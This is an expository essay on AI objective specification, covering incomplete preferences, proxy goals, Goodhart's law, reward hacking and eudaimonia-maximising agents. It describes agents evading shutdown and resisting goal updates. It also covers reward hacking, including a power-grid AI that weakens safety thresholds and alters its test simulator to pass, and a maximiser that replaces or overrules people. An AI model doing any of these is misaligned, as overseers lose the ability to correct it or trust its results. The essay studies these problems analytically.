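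Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, want to use non-Archimedean preferences, under which no quantity of one good, however large, can be worth as much as the smallest amount of another. An expected utility maximiser will evade an instruction to shut down if it values finishing its task more than complying. They would give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task could make up for evading the instruction.

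Whether strict priority limits the damage depends on which aim comes first. An agent that puts paperclips strictly above human welfare would give all 90 of its units to paperclips, and welfare would affect its choices only when two plans had exactly the same expected number of paperclips. Such ties hardly ever happen in an uncertain world, because almost anything the agent does will slightly change that number, so in practice its second aim would have almost no effect. The shutdown proposal has a similar problem. If an agent can only comply or not comply, ties are common and the task gets done. If it can always make its compliance a little more certain by testing the off switch again, it may never start the task.

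### Incomplete preferences

An agent may also have no ranking between some of its options. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) explains how this differs from indifference. Someone offered two pots of ten dollars each won't prefer either. If adding a dollar to one pot makes her prefer it, she was indifferent before. She may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates the completeness axiom, so no utility function represents its preferences.

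Many writers on AI risk have argued that advanced agents won't have gaps in their preferences. They cite "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns both dominated strategies and expected utility, but it assumes complete preferences.

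There are, however, money-pump arguments. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defines them in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) as arguments that aim to show that an otherwise rational agent who breaks some rule could end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. In the argument for completeness, the woman starts with the egg and a dollar. Somebody offers her the album in exchange for both, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer what she has. Then they offer her the egg without the dollar in exchange for the album, and she may accept again. If she accepts both trades, she ends up with the egg she started with and has lost the dollar.

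Thornley replies that she may also refuse. She can avoid every such trap by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. So once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from the later ones.

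### Would an agent fill its gaps?

In 2019, John Wentworth argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences could be perfectly rational. He compared such an agent to a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto, and thought that financial markets work this way. Four years later, a conversation with Nate Soares changed his mind. Soares published a version of that conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that such a committee would do better to give up some of its vetoes.

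Their example is a pizza that John and David have to share. They start with one topping and get random offers to swap it for another. Both must agree to a swap. Their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Suppose they will face one of these two offers, each equally likely, and sign a contract in advance to accept whichever comes. The move to anchovy would lose John 1 unit of utility and gain David 2, while the move to pepperoni would gain John 2 and lose David 1, so each gains 1/2 on average. The contract leaves their chance of ending up with anchovy at 1/2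 and replaces a 1/2 chance of mushroom with a 1/2 chance of pepperoni.

If chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni were twice as common, the contract would be unfair to David. So Wentworth and Lorell add a random element, and David might give up his veto with a probability of only one half. They claim that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between either of them and a third option, C. An agent with no such set of options already behaves like a utility maximiser. So an agent with gaps in its preferences would have a reason to keep committing itself to more complete ones until it became a utility maximiser.

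Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list its weak points. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they consider a swap, which is odd. The two men also have to agree about which offers are likely. The example relies on a rule letting either man block any single swap he dislikes. If they knew an offer of pepperoni was coming, they could accept the anchovy as a step towards it without any contract. Thornley's policy works in that situation, where the agent knows what it will be offered, whereas the contract is most useful when the offers are random.

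If John and David can toss coins to choose between plans, the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set. By the theorem about convex sets, any plan that can't be improved for one of them without making the other worse off maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. So in any one situation, a committee that plans well will act as some utility maximiser would. Its preferences don't determine which one, and it might act like a different one in another situation. Thornley is right that nothing forces an agent to have complete preferences, but gaps in its preferences don't make it less competent at getting what it wants.

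It is also unclear how much pressure a real agent would face to close the gaps in its preferences. A company board that votes by majority can have preferences that run in a circle, which is worse than having gaps. If three directors rank three factory sites, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, a majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. In theory this exposes the board to a money pump. Companies still vote by majority because hardly anyone can exploit one, and people who want to take a company's money have easier methods, such as fraud.

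### Would agents with gaps do less damage?

An agent with gaps in its preferences can still seek more resources at the expense of things it doesn't value. A committee with one member who wants paperclips and one who wants staples may never agree on how to divide its steel, but both will vote to acquire more. If neither cares about gardens, neither will veto digging up a neighbour's garden.

A veto does matter for something that one member cares about. In a weighted sum, an aim with a small weight can lose everything, as B and C did when A took all 90 units. A member with a veto can block any plan that leaves its aim worse off than before, however much the others would gain. Incomplete preferences could therefore protect a minor aim better than a utility function that gives it a small weight. But if Wentworth and Lorell are right, the members have a reason to bargain their vetoes away, so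 the protection would last only if the agent couldn't or wouldn't make such contracts.

Thornley wants to use gaps for the narrower purpose of making agents that don't resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents act in small simulated grids, where they can make the game last longer by moving onto certain buttons. The training reward encourages them to choose at random among the available lengths. An agent that doesn't prefer longer histories to shorter ones has no reason to fight for more time, so this gap would remove one motive for harming people. But it would not change the agent's preferences between histories of equal length. An agent that makes paperclips for exactly one year, and doesn't care whether the year is extended, could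 still use up everything within reach during that year.

Some incomplete preferences also come from people. Developers often train language models by asking human raters which of two answers is better. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the raters have to choose even when they cannot compare the answers. Such a rater may choose differently on another day, and her choices will then look irrational under a model of her preferences that assumes they are complete.

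### One reward or several

A similar dispute arose in reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a number called a reward after each step and learns to make the total as high as possible. David Silver and three colleagues proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected to the assumption that reward should be a scalar, meaning a single number. They argued that some kinds of intelligence require separate rewards for separate aims, and that using a single reward carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

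Some goals can't be expressed as rewards for individual steps. Suppose an agent acts twice, making a paperclip or a staple each time, and we want it to make one of each, in either order. If the reward depends only on what the agent makes at each step, then for "staple, then paperclip" to beat two paperclips, a staple must earn more than a paperclip at the first step. But for "paperclip, then staple" to beat two staples, a paperclip must earn more than a staple there. No reward can satisfy both conditions, even if the rewards at the second step are completely different. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks like this which no reward based only on the current state and action can capture. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a single reward is enough. The agent's preferences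 must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a further condition on how it compares outcomes that arrive at different times.

These results limit what a reward without memory can do. A reward that can take the first step into account solves the paperclip-and-staple problem by giving 1 at the second step if the agent makes something different from what it made at the first, and 0 otherwise. Separate rewards have practical advantages, since designers can see how an agent is doing on each aim and change the balance without starting again.

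## An agent whose goal omits something people value

People can build an agent for their own benefit and still leave something they value out of its goal, because they forget it, can't measure it or can't put it into words. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the likely result. A system that optimises a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution terrible. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

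Suppose a self-driving taxi's only goal is to reach the airport as fast as possible. The goal omits both the passenger's comfort and the radio's volume. Taking each corner harder saves slightly more time, so the taxi sacrifices as much comfort as it can, but it leaves the radio alone because the volume doesn't affect the journey time. An agent has a reason to change something its goal omits only if it can trade it for progress toward that goal. Russell expected capable systems to find many such trades. He also endorsed the argument for instrumental convergence, in a longer extract reprinted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

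The remark is easiest to defend for agents that maximise something. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says the remark is less obvious when the variables in the objective only need to take plausible values, but that aiming for a steady value can also be dangerous. A taxi that only has to arrive at about three o'clock can drive normally, but one that has to make its arrival time as predictable as possible has a reason to clear all the other cars off the road.

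### A robot with an incomplete goal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when omitting something people value from an agent's goal leaves them worse off, and by how much. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a human wants more of each but can increase them only through a robot.

- The human's utility, U, goes up whenever any attribute goes up.
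- A constraint, C, limits which combinations of attributes are possible. Every attribute uses some of the same resources, so once the robot reaches the limit, it can't raise one attribute without lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor, below which it can't fall.
- The robot's goal is a proxy, a stand-in for U that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

The robot starts with the world as it is and gradually changes it until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows. If the proxy has no highest value, the robot keeps raising it forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot changes the world.

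Their example is a system that recommends content to website users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement. Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7.

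| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises to 20, the highest total possible, and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and utility ended lower than it began each time.

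They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one of them were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention, so it wouldn't have finished. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this may not be a bad outcome, because the floor may be tolerable. In the table the loss is modest because diversity and well-being stop at zero. (Pushing them below zero would free no resources, since the square of a negative number is positive.)

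Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that, for any level of utility u, however low, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, meaning it is bounded and includes its edges. Loosely, if someone keeps changing the world in any one direction, the result eventually becomes either impossible or worse than u. The second condition is that the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough for things to get very bad before the attribute reaches it.

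The argument that these conditions are sufficient starts with the set of possible states that have a utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states, P, has the highest proxy score. If an omitted attribute is above its floor at P, the robot can lower it slightly and use the resources to raise a mentioned one. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than P, so its utility must be less than u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy as far as it can will therefore leave the human with less than u, whatever route it takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that without compactness a robot could maximise some incomplete proxy while repeatedly returning to states with a utility of at least u.

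The theorem applies whenever J is less than L, meaning that the proxy omits at least one attribute the human cares about. If the two conditions hold, a robot whose proxy includes 999 of the human's 1,000 attributes can still do unlimited damage through the one it omits.

Whether the first condition holds depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility the human gains from it per unit of resources:

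sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the amount of the attribute. Under some more technical assumptions, compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as its amount grows, and eventually falls towards zero. This is a form of diminishing returns. Earlier, diminishing returns in an agent's own utility function made it divide its resources among its aims. Diminishing returns in the human's utility function make the omission worse, because the extra revenue is worth less and less to the human as the robot takes away the last of something else.

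### Changing the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several remedies work within their model. One is to have the robot keep every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility, since nothing else has changed. But the robot must avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it, and it may achieve very little. In the recommender example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves so few resources that revenue and engagement can't rise above 1 each.

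Another approach is to let the human change the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the human reacted. The safest policy against such a robot is to switch it off immediately. The approach is more promising if the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from the omitted attributes only what it can use. The human should then put the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy, and any small enough efficient improvement in the proxy will also raise utility. She updates the proxy as the sensitivities change.

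In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its amount. At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers picked the right proxy, but they were wrong to leave it in place. They would do better with regular updates, though they might not reach the best state. If the system takes resources from diversity first, it can reach a point where revenue, engagement and diversity are all at about 4.1, well-being is still 7, and total utility is about 19.4. The guarantee no longer applies there, because three attributes tie as the most sensitive and the proxy can include only two.

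The human can reach the best possible state by combining the two remedies. At each step she puts only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the others fixed. The robot could first trade diversity for revenue until both reached 5, then trade well-being for engagement in the same way, which would bring utility to 20.

These remedies require the human to know how much she cares about every attribute, including those she couldn't put in the proxy, and to notice changes faster than the robot makes them. The robot also has to let her update its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say this must be ensured, but a wrapper-mind that already had the proxy as its fixed goal would have a reason to prevent such updates.

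### Goodhart's law at extreme values

In the recommender example, the proxy is a good guide at first but later becomes a bad one. This illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant listed four ways this can happen. In one of them, extremal Goodhart, a proxy that follows the goal over the ordinary range of cases fails at extreme values. For example, weight indicates children's health fairly well in a hungry village, but it stops doing so if somebody feeds the children to make them as heavy as possible.

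El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how badly a proxy fails depends on the tail of the gap between the proxy and the goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. Suppose an agent can choose among a million plans whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The proxy usually gets a plan's value right to within 1, but it overrates one plan in 10,000 by anything from a thousand to a hundred thousand. An agent that looks at ten plans will usually pick one worth 8 or more. If it looks at all million, it will find about a hundred that the proxy wildly overrates and pick the most overrated of them, which on average is worth about 5, no better than a plan chosen at random.

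El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless, whereas in the strong form it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the proxy becomes less informative as the agent optimises it but the goal still reaches its maximum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation tends to remain useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the gap between proxy and goal, because exceptionally high scores then usually come from exceptionally good plans.

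The errors in the million plans' scores are unrelated to the plans' true values, so the agent ends up with an average plan. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the robot gets its highest scores by taking resources from things the human values, so the gap between score and true value is widest where the robot has done the most damage.

### When a shorter list is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any incomplete reward is safe to optimise. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on a proxy reward but poorly on the true one. They call a pair of rewards hackable if switching from one policy (a complete rule for how to act) to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can lower the true reward.

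*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is truly worth 1, but the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy reward is safe, because any increase in it adds at least 1 in true value and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic alone then earns more reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, but is truly worth half as much. In this house, leaving rooms out of the reward does no harm as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single rewarded room.

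Even the safe reward stops being safe if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning the attic and kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If the robot instead always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time, it scores 1.5 on both on average, so its proxy reward rises while its true reward falls.

Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this always happens if the robot can use any policy at all, including random ones. The only unhackable pairs are then those in which both rewards rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same score. For robots that can remember a coin toss, the proof is short. If two rewards never disagree, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. Now suppose a third policy is 40% of the way from worst to best by the proxy, but 60% of the way by the true reward. Compare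 it with tossing a fair coin between the best and worst policies and sticking to the result, which is halfway up both scales. The coin toss is better than the third policy by the proxy and worse by the true reward, so the rewards disagree after all. To avoid this, every policy must be equally far up both scales. (Skalse and colleagues needed a different argument for robots without memory.)

This theorem doesn't need diminishing returns or a shared resource, but it establishes much less than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. It shows that an improvement on the proxy could make things worse, but not that an agent would find such an improvement or that the loss would be large. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would do badly on a dishwashing reward and very well by what people want. Their definition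 counts that reward as hackable, even though this case is no cause for concern. They also proved that if the robot has only finitely many policies, and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, every reward has a proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to it.

Later work has used a looser definition of reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), it occurs only if optimising a proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way of correcting a proxy and proves that it rules out hacking in this sense. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the total true reward, so a policy could pass the test while eliminating something people value, if it gained enough reward elsewhere to make up for the loss.

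### Results from 2026

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives the omitted attributes no weight. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, instead consider an AI that has absorbed some of its designers' real aims but also responds to an evaluation that covers only some of them. Suppose it has 100 minutes for two equally important parts of a job, and the quality of each part grows with the square root of the time spent on it. The best split is 50 minutes each. Now suppose the evaluation covers only the first part and influences the AI's behaviour as much as the designers' real aims do. The second part then has half the weight of the first, so the AI spends 80 minutes on the first part and 20 on the second.

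So some concern for the omitted part limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. The second part gets as much as 20 minutes because, with square roots, the first few minutes are extremely productive. Where a little time achieves little, the AI may give the omitted part none. Wang and Huang take the basic result from economics, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees shift their effort towards the tasks their employers can measure.

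Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as an AI acquires more tools, since designers must check how the tools work together as well as how each one works alone. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed share of the pairs interact, and the evaluation budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the fraction of tools and interactions it covers falls towards zero. But this calculation counts every interaction equally, and designers who tested the most important ones first might lose much less than the fraction suggests.

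Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to specify to be safe. They note that most examples of reward hacking in the earlier literature were benign, and that designers could usually fix the reward afterwards. They are concerned with highly capable agents whose fixed objective depends only on outcomes. The danger comes from competence, since a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the whole world, while an untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over. In one of their examples, an AI runs the software for a power grid and has to minimise outages while passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the thresholds that trigger them, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. It then alters the simulator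 so that it still passes the tests.

They prove a lower limit on how much information about the designers' values a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × d

Here d grows with the difficulty of identifying a single safe outcome, and a is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most easily attained outcome if it tried. Designers need fallbacks because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible. If a is one in a million, they need roughly a million fallbacks. Describing a single outcome for a coding agent, including everything the agent would observe, might take terabytes.

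The formula assumes that knowing how much people value one outcome gives no information about how much they value any other. This is a strong assumption, because an agent that learns that people hate a poisoned river can guess what they would think of a poisoned lake. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of equally valuable outcomes. They argue that the number of fallbacks could still be enormous, but this version also assumes that an agent learns nothing about one group from another. The result is therefore less convincing for human values, which have a good deal of pattern, than for values with none.

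Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designers can give, some proxy will do better than an uninformed policy if it is optimised by the right limited amount. The recommender system behaved similarly, gaining 4 units of utility before it started to lose them, so anyone relying on this result has to know when to stop optimising.

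### Liking two things out of three

In the comments on *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, Donald Hobson disputed nostalgebraist's claim that a wrapper-mind will ruin anything outside the preferences you share with it. He thought that if you like X, Y and Z, and the other mind likes X and Y, the result would probably still be pretty good for you.

Their disagreement depends on how people's values combine. Suppose people have 30 units each of X, Y and Z. An agent that values only X and Y moves Z's resources to the other two, leaving 45, 45 and 0. Being very capable, it then doubles its output to 90, 90 and 0. Here is how people fare under three different utility functions:

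| People's utility | 30/30/30 | 45/45/0 | 90/90/0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Sum of square roots | 16.4 | 13.4 | 19.0 |
| Product | 27,000 | 0 | 0 |

If people's utility is the sum of the goods, Hobson is right, because the reallocation doesn't lower their utility and the growth doubles it. A sum describes goods that can fully replace one another, such as electricity from three power stations or money in three bank accounts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem doesn't apply to such goods, because people lose nothing by trading any amount of Z for the same amount of X.

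With square roots, the agent makes people worse off at first, and they break even only once it has raised X and Y to 67.5 each. Losing Z completely does limited harm because the square root of zero is zero, so diminishing returns alone don't make the damage unlimited. Music, sport and good food are plausibly like this. A world without music would be poorer, but enough of other pleasures might make up for it.

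With the product, nostalgebraist is right, and no amount of growth in X and Y helps when Z is zero. A person with no water gets no benefit from twice as much food. This holds even if Z seems to play a small part. If utility were X times Y times the hundredth root of Z, it would still be zero when Z was zero. The product ranks positive amounts exactly as an equally weighted sum of their logarithms does, and the logarithm of Z falls without limit as Z approaches zero.

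The most obvious necessities may be safer than the table suggests, however, because they are also means to other things. If X is people enjoying music, the agent has to keep people alive to enjoy it, so it will supply air, water and food without valuing them for their own sake. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute competes with the others for resources, and none depends on another in this way. Hobson should worry about losing things that people need but that X and Y don't depend on. Suppose Z is people's freedom to decide how to live, and a life without it would be worth nothing to them. An agent that wanted only to maximise musical enjoyment might keep people healthy and entertained while making every decision for them.

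Adding more aims to the agent's goal doesn't help people unless Z is among them. Suppose the agent values X, Y and 998 other things that mean nothing to people, and divides its 90 units equally among them all. People now get 0.09 units each of X and Y, far less than the 45 they got from the agent with two aims, and still no Z. If Z replaces one of the 998, they get 0.09 units of that too. These amounts are small, but they grow as the agent becomes more productive. After its output doubles nine times, people have about 46 units of each, more than they started with, so they are better off even if their utility is the product of the three amounts. With that utility, an agent that gives Z no weight can keep doubling its output forever without making them better off.

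The agent can do this damage without disliking anybody. Jeff Rose argued in the same comments that few of the goals an AGI might have are specifically about harming or helping people. For that reason, he thought eternal torture was very unlikely and extinction as a by-product, as with the paperclip maximiser, was much more likely. Z falls to zero in the table because the resources that supported it can produce more X and Y. If Z needed nothing that X and Y could use, the agent would leave it alone, like the radio in the taxi. If producing X also produced Z, as growing woodland also brings birdsong, people might even end up with more Z.

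Hobson used an apple orchard to show that wrapper-minds with different goals needn't be enemies. An AI that maximises apples will steal your orchard if it can do so without damaging the trees, but it would rather buy apples from you than see the orchard destroyed in a war. The trees are safe because they produce what the AI values, but you keep the orchard only while the AI would get more apples by trading with you than by taking it.

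## An agent that maximises human eudaimonia

The agents described so far damage what their goals leave out, so an obvious remedy is a goal that leaves nothing out. Suppose a superintelligence has a utility function that counts everything that makes a human life go well, in the right proportions, and pursues the total as hard as the paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips. It would be maximising eudaimonia, an ancient Greek word translated as "happiness" or "flourishing".

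### From Aristotle to machines

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asked what people want for its own sake, and as the purpose of everything else they want. He thought nearly everyone would call it eudaimonia but disagree about what it was. He ruled out money because people want it only for what it buys, honour because it depends on whoever bestows it, and a life of mere pleasure because he thought it fit for cattle. His own answer was activity in accordance with virtue, over a complete life. Someone who slept through her whole life would not flourish, however good her character, and even an active person needs friends, some money and some luck.

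Writers on AI use "eudaimonia" more loosely than Aristotle did, to mean human flourishing with all its parts, such as love, knowledge, play, freedom and novelty. They keep his view that a good life has many parts and isn't just pleasure. His idea that flourishing is something people do is harder to reconcile with a machine that maximises a total.

Even if the agent's goal captured human flourishing exactly, the agent might harm things that aren't part of human flourishing, such as wild animals. If the goal were slightly wrong, the agent might harm people.

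### Why the goal would be long

Nobody has written down a utility function for human eudaimonia. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, explains why it would be long by imagining a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that may reset time, with a probability that depends on how things turn out. If its owner tosses a coin and sets the chance of a reset at 99% for heads and 1% for tails, heads avoids a reset 1% of the time and tails 99% of the time, so the odds of seeing tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1. The pump has no mind and only makes some outcomes more likely than others.

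The owner, who uses a wheelchair, is outside a burning building, and the owner's elderly mother is inside. The pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so the owner shows it a photograph of her and sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the owner forbids explosions, she may fall from a window and break her neck instead.

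Each patch rules out one disaster, but the owner cares about far more than anyone could patch in. The owner wants her alive, unburned and not terrified, and would sadly accept the family dog's death to save her. Would the owner also give up every surviving copy of a Bach fugue? Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes a person's entire morality. He grants that this morality has a finite Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce all the person's judgements, but he doesn't think it is small.

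In 2024 he added a note complaining that people had misread the post as a claim that AI would find human values hard to understand. He meant that a machine's *goal* would have to contain a lot of information. A machine might predict everything the owner would say about the fire and still aim only to increase the mother's distance from the building.

The strength of the pump matters as well as the length of the wish, and a weak pump is fairly safe even with a bad wish. Suppose a rescue is normally 10,000 times as likely as an explosion that throws her clear. If the explosion survives resets twice as often as the rescue, the rescue is still 5,000 times as likely. If the explosion survives a million times as often, it becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue.

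### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claims that human value has several parts whose loss would each make the future worthless, though he doesn't say this of every part. This goes further than saying that human value has many parts, since a cookbook has many recipes and is still useful with a few missing. His best-known example is boredom, people's desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind that shared all human values except this one might find one excellent experience and replay it forever.

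This example uses invented numbers to show how much value can be lost when a goal is missing one part. Suppose the mind agrees with people about how good every experience is the first time, but has no rule about repetition. It has a trillion moments to fill. By human standards, the best experience it can find is worth 9.9 the first time, and each repeat is worth half as much as the time before, so the total never exceeds 19.8. Different experiences worth 8 on average would fill the same moments with a value of 8 trillion. But the mind prefers the replay because it counts every repeat at full value, for a total of 9.9 trillion.

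Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not develop anything like human boredom, even though it must try new things to find better options. He thinks most maximisers would explore only as long as exploring helped them meet their goal, and then repeat the best thing they had found. People, however, get bored and want novelty even when there is nothing better to discover.

He gives two other examples. A mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether the discovery or the friend was real. Or it might value real discoveries but not conscious experience, and fill the universe with achievements that nobody enjoys, though he isn't sure this second case is possible. If he is right, the missing part works like Z in the product of X, Y and Z.

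### What an exactly right agent does to everything else

Now suppose that the goal omits nothing, and that the agent maximises the total flourishing of all human lives. The table compares this agent with the paperclip maximiser. In the table, "useful" describes something that is a means to the agent's goal.

| | Paperclip maximiser | Eudaimonia maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | Outside the goal, though their atoms are useful. It kills them. | Inside. It looks after them, unless other human lives would add more to the total. |
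| People who reject its idea of flourishing | Outside. It treats them like everyone else. | Their flourishing is inside, but their objections count only as part of it. It may overrule them. |
| Wild animals | Outside. It turns their habitat into raw material. | Outside, though useful where people enjoy them. It keeps some and clears the rest. |
| Unused matter | Useful. It makes paperclips. | Useful. It makes places for people to live, and more people. |
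| Alien minds | Outside. It takes their matter when that pays. | Outside, though perhaps useful as company. It may keep a few neighbours. |
| Rival AIs | Outside, and a threat. It fights them or bargains. | The same. |

The first row shows the largest difference between the two agents, but that difference protects living people less than one might hope. *Being nicer than Clippy*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, compares the paperclip maximiser ("Clippy") with total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. In theory, a powerful enough utilitarian would also kill everyone, because human bodies use matter inefficiently to produce pleasure. Carlsmith notes that replacing pleasure with a richer good doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the resources that keep one person alive could instead run a thousand simulated human lives, each with as much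 love, knowledge and freedom as hers. If those lives count, replacing her adds 999 lives' worth of flourishing to the total.

Most people would refuse to do this, and Yudkowsky doesn't think they would want to. In an interview, he asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer run by very slow aliens whose society he disliked. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman would not slaughter the aliens to escape. Carlsmith calls what would hold Fridman back "niceness", which involves giving weight to what other agents want because they want it. A nice agent would treat the aliens' wish to live as a reason in itself not to kill them, whereas the eudaimonia maximiser considers only how a death affects total human eudaimonia.

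One could object that a goal that permits replacing everyone alive can't be exactly right. But then the right goal must include rules about how to treat people, as well as a measure of how much flourishing there is.

The same difficulty affects people who reject the agent's idea of a good life. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding group of humans who spend their own money on paperclips and keep neat stacks of them in their gardens. Others collect stamps or watch bad television while drunk. Liberal societies mostly leave such people alone. Carlsmith calls wishes about what others do in a sphere that is properly theirs "meddling preferences", and points out that a theory that ranks whole worlds by their goodness will usually include many of them. The eudaimonia maximiser values freedom, but only as one good among others. If leaving the television viewer alone preserves 3 units of value from freedom,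 and improving his evenings against his will adds 5 units of value from other goods, the agent will intervene.

Wild animals do better under this agent than under the paperclip maximiser, because many people love them. Since contact with reality is part of flourishing, those people need real deer, not convincing fakes. But the agent will keep a stretch of forest only if it does more for people as forest than as anything else. If a deer suffers without anyone ever knowing, and no human life is worse as a result, its suffering doesn't affect the total human flourishing that the agent maximises. Carlsmith leaves open whether wild animals have rights to their territory, but this agent acts as if they have none, because its utility function gives animals no claims of their own.

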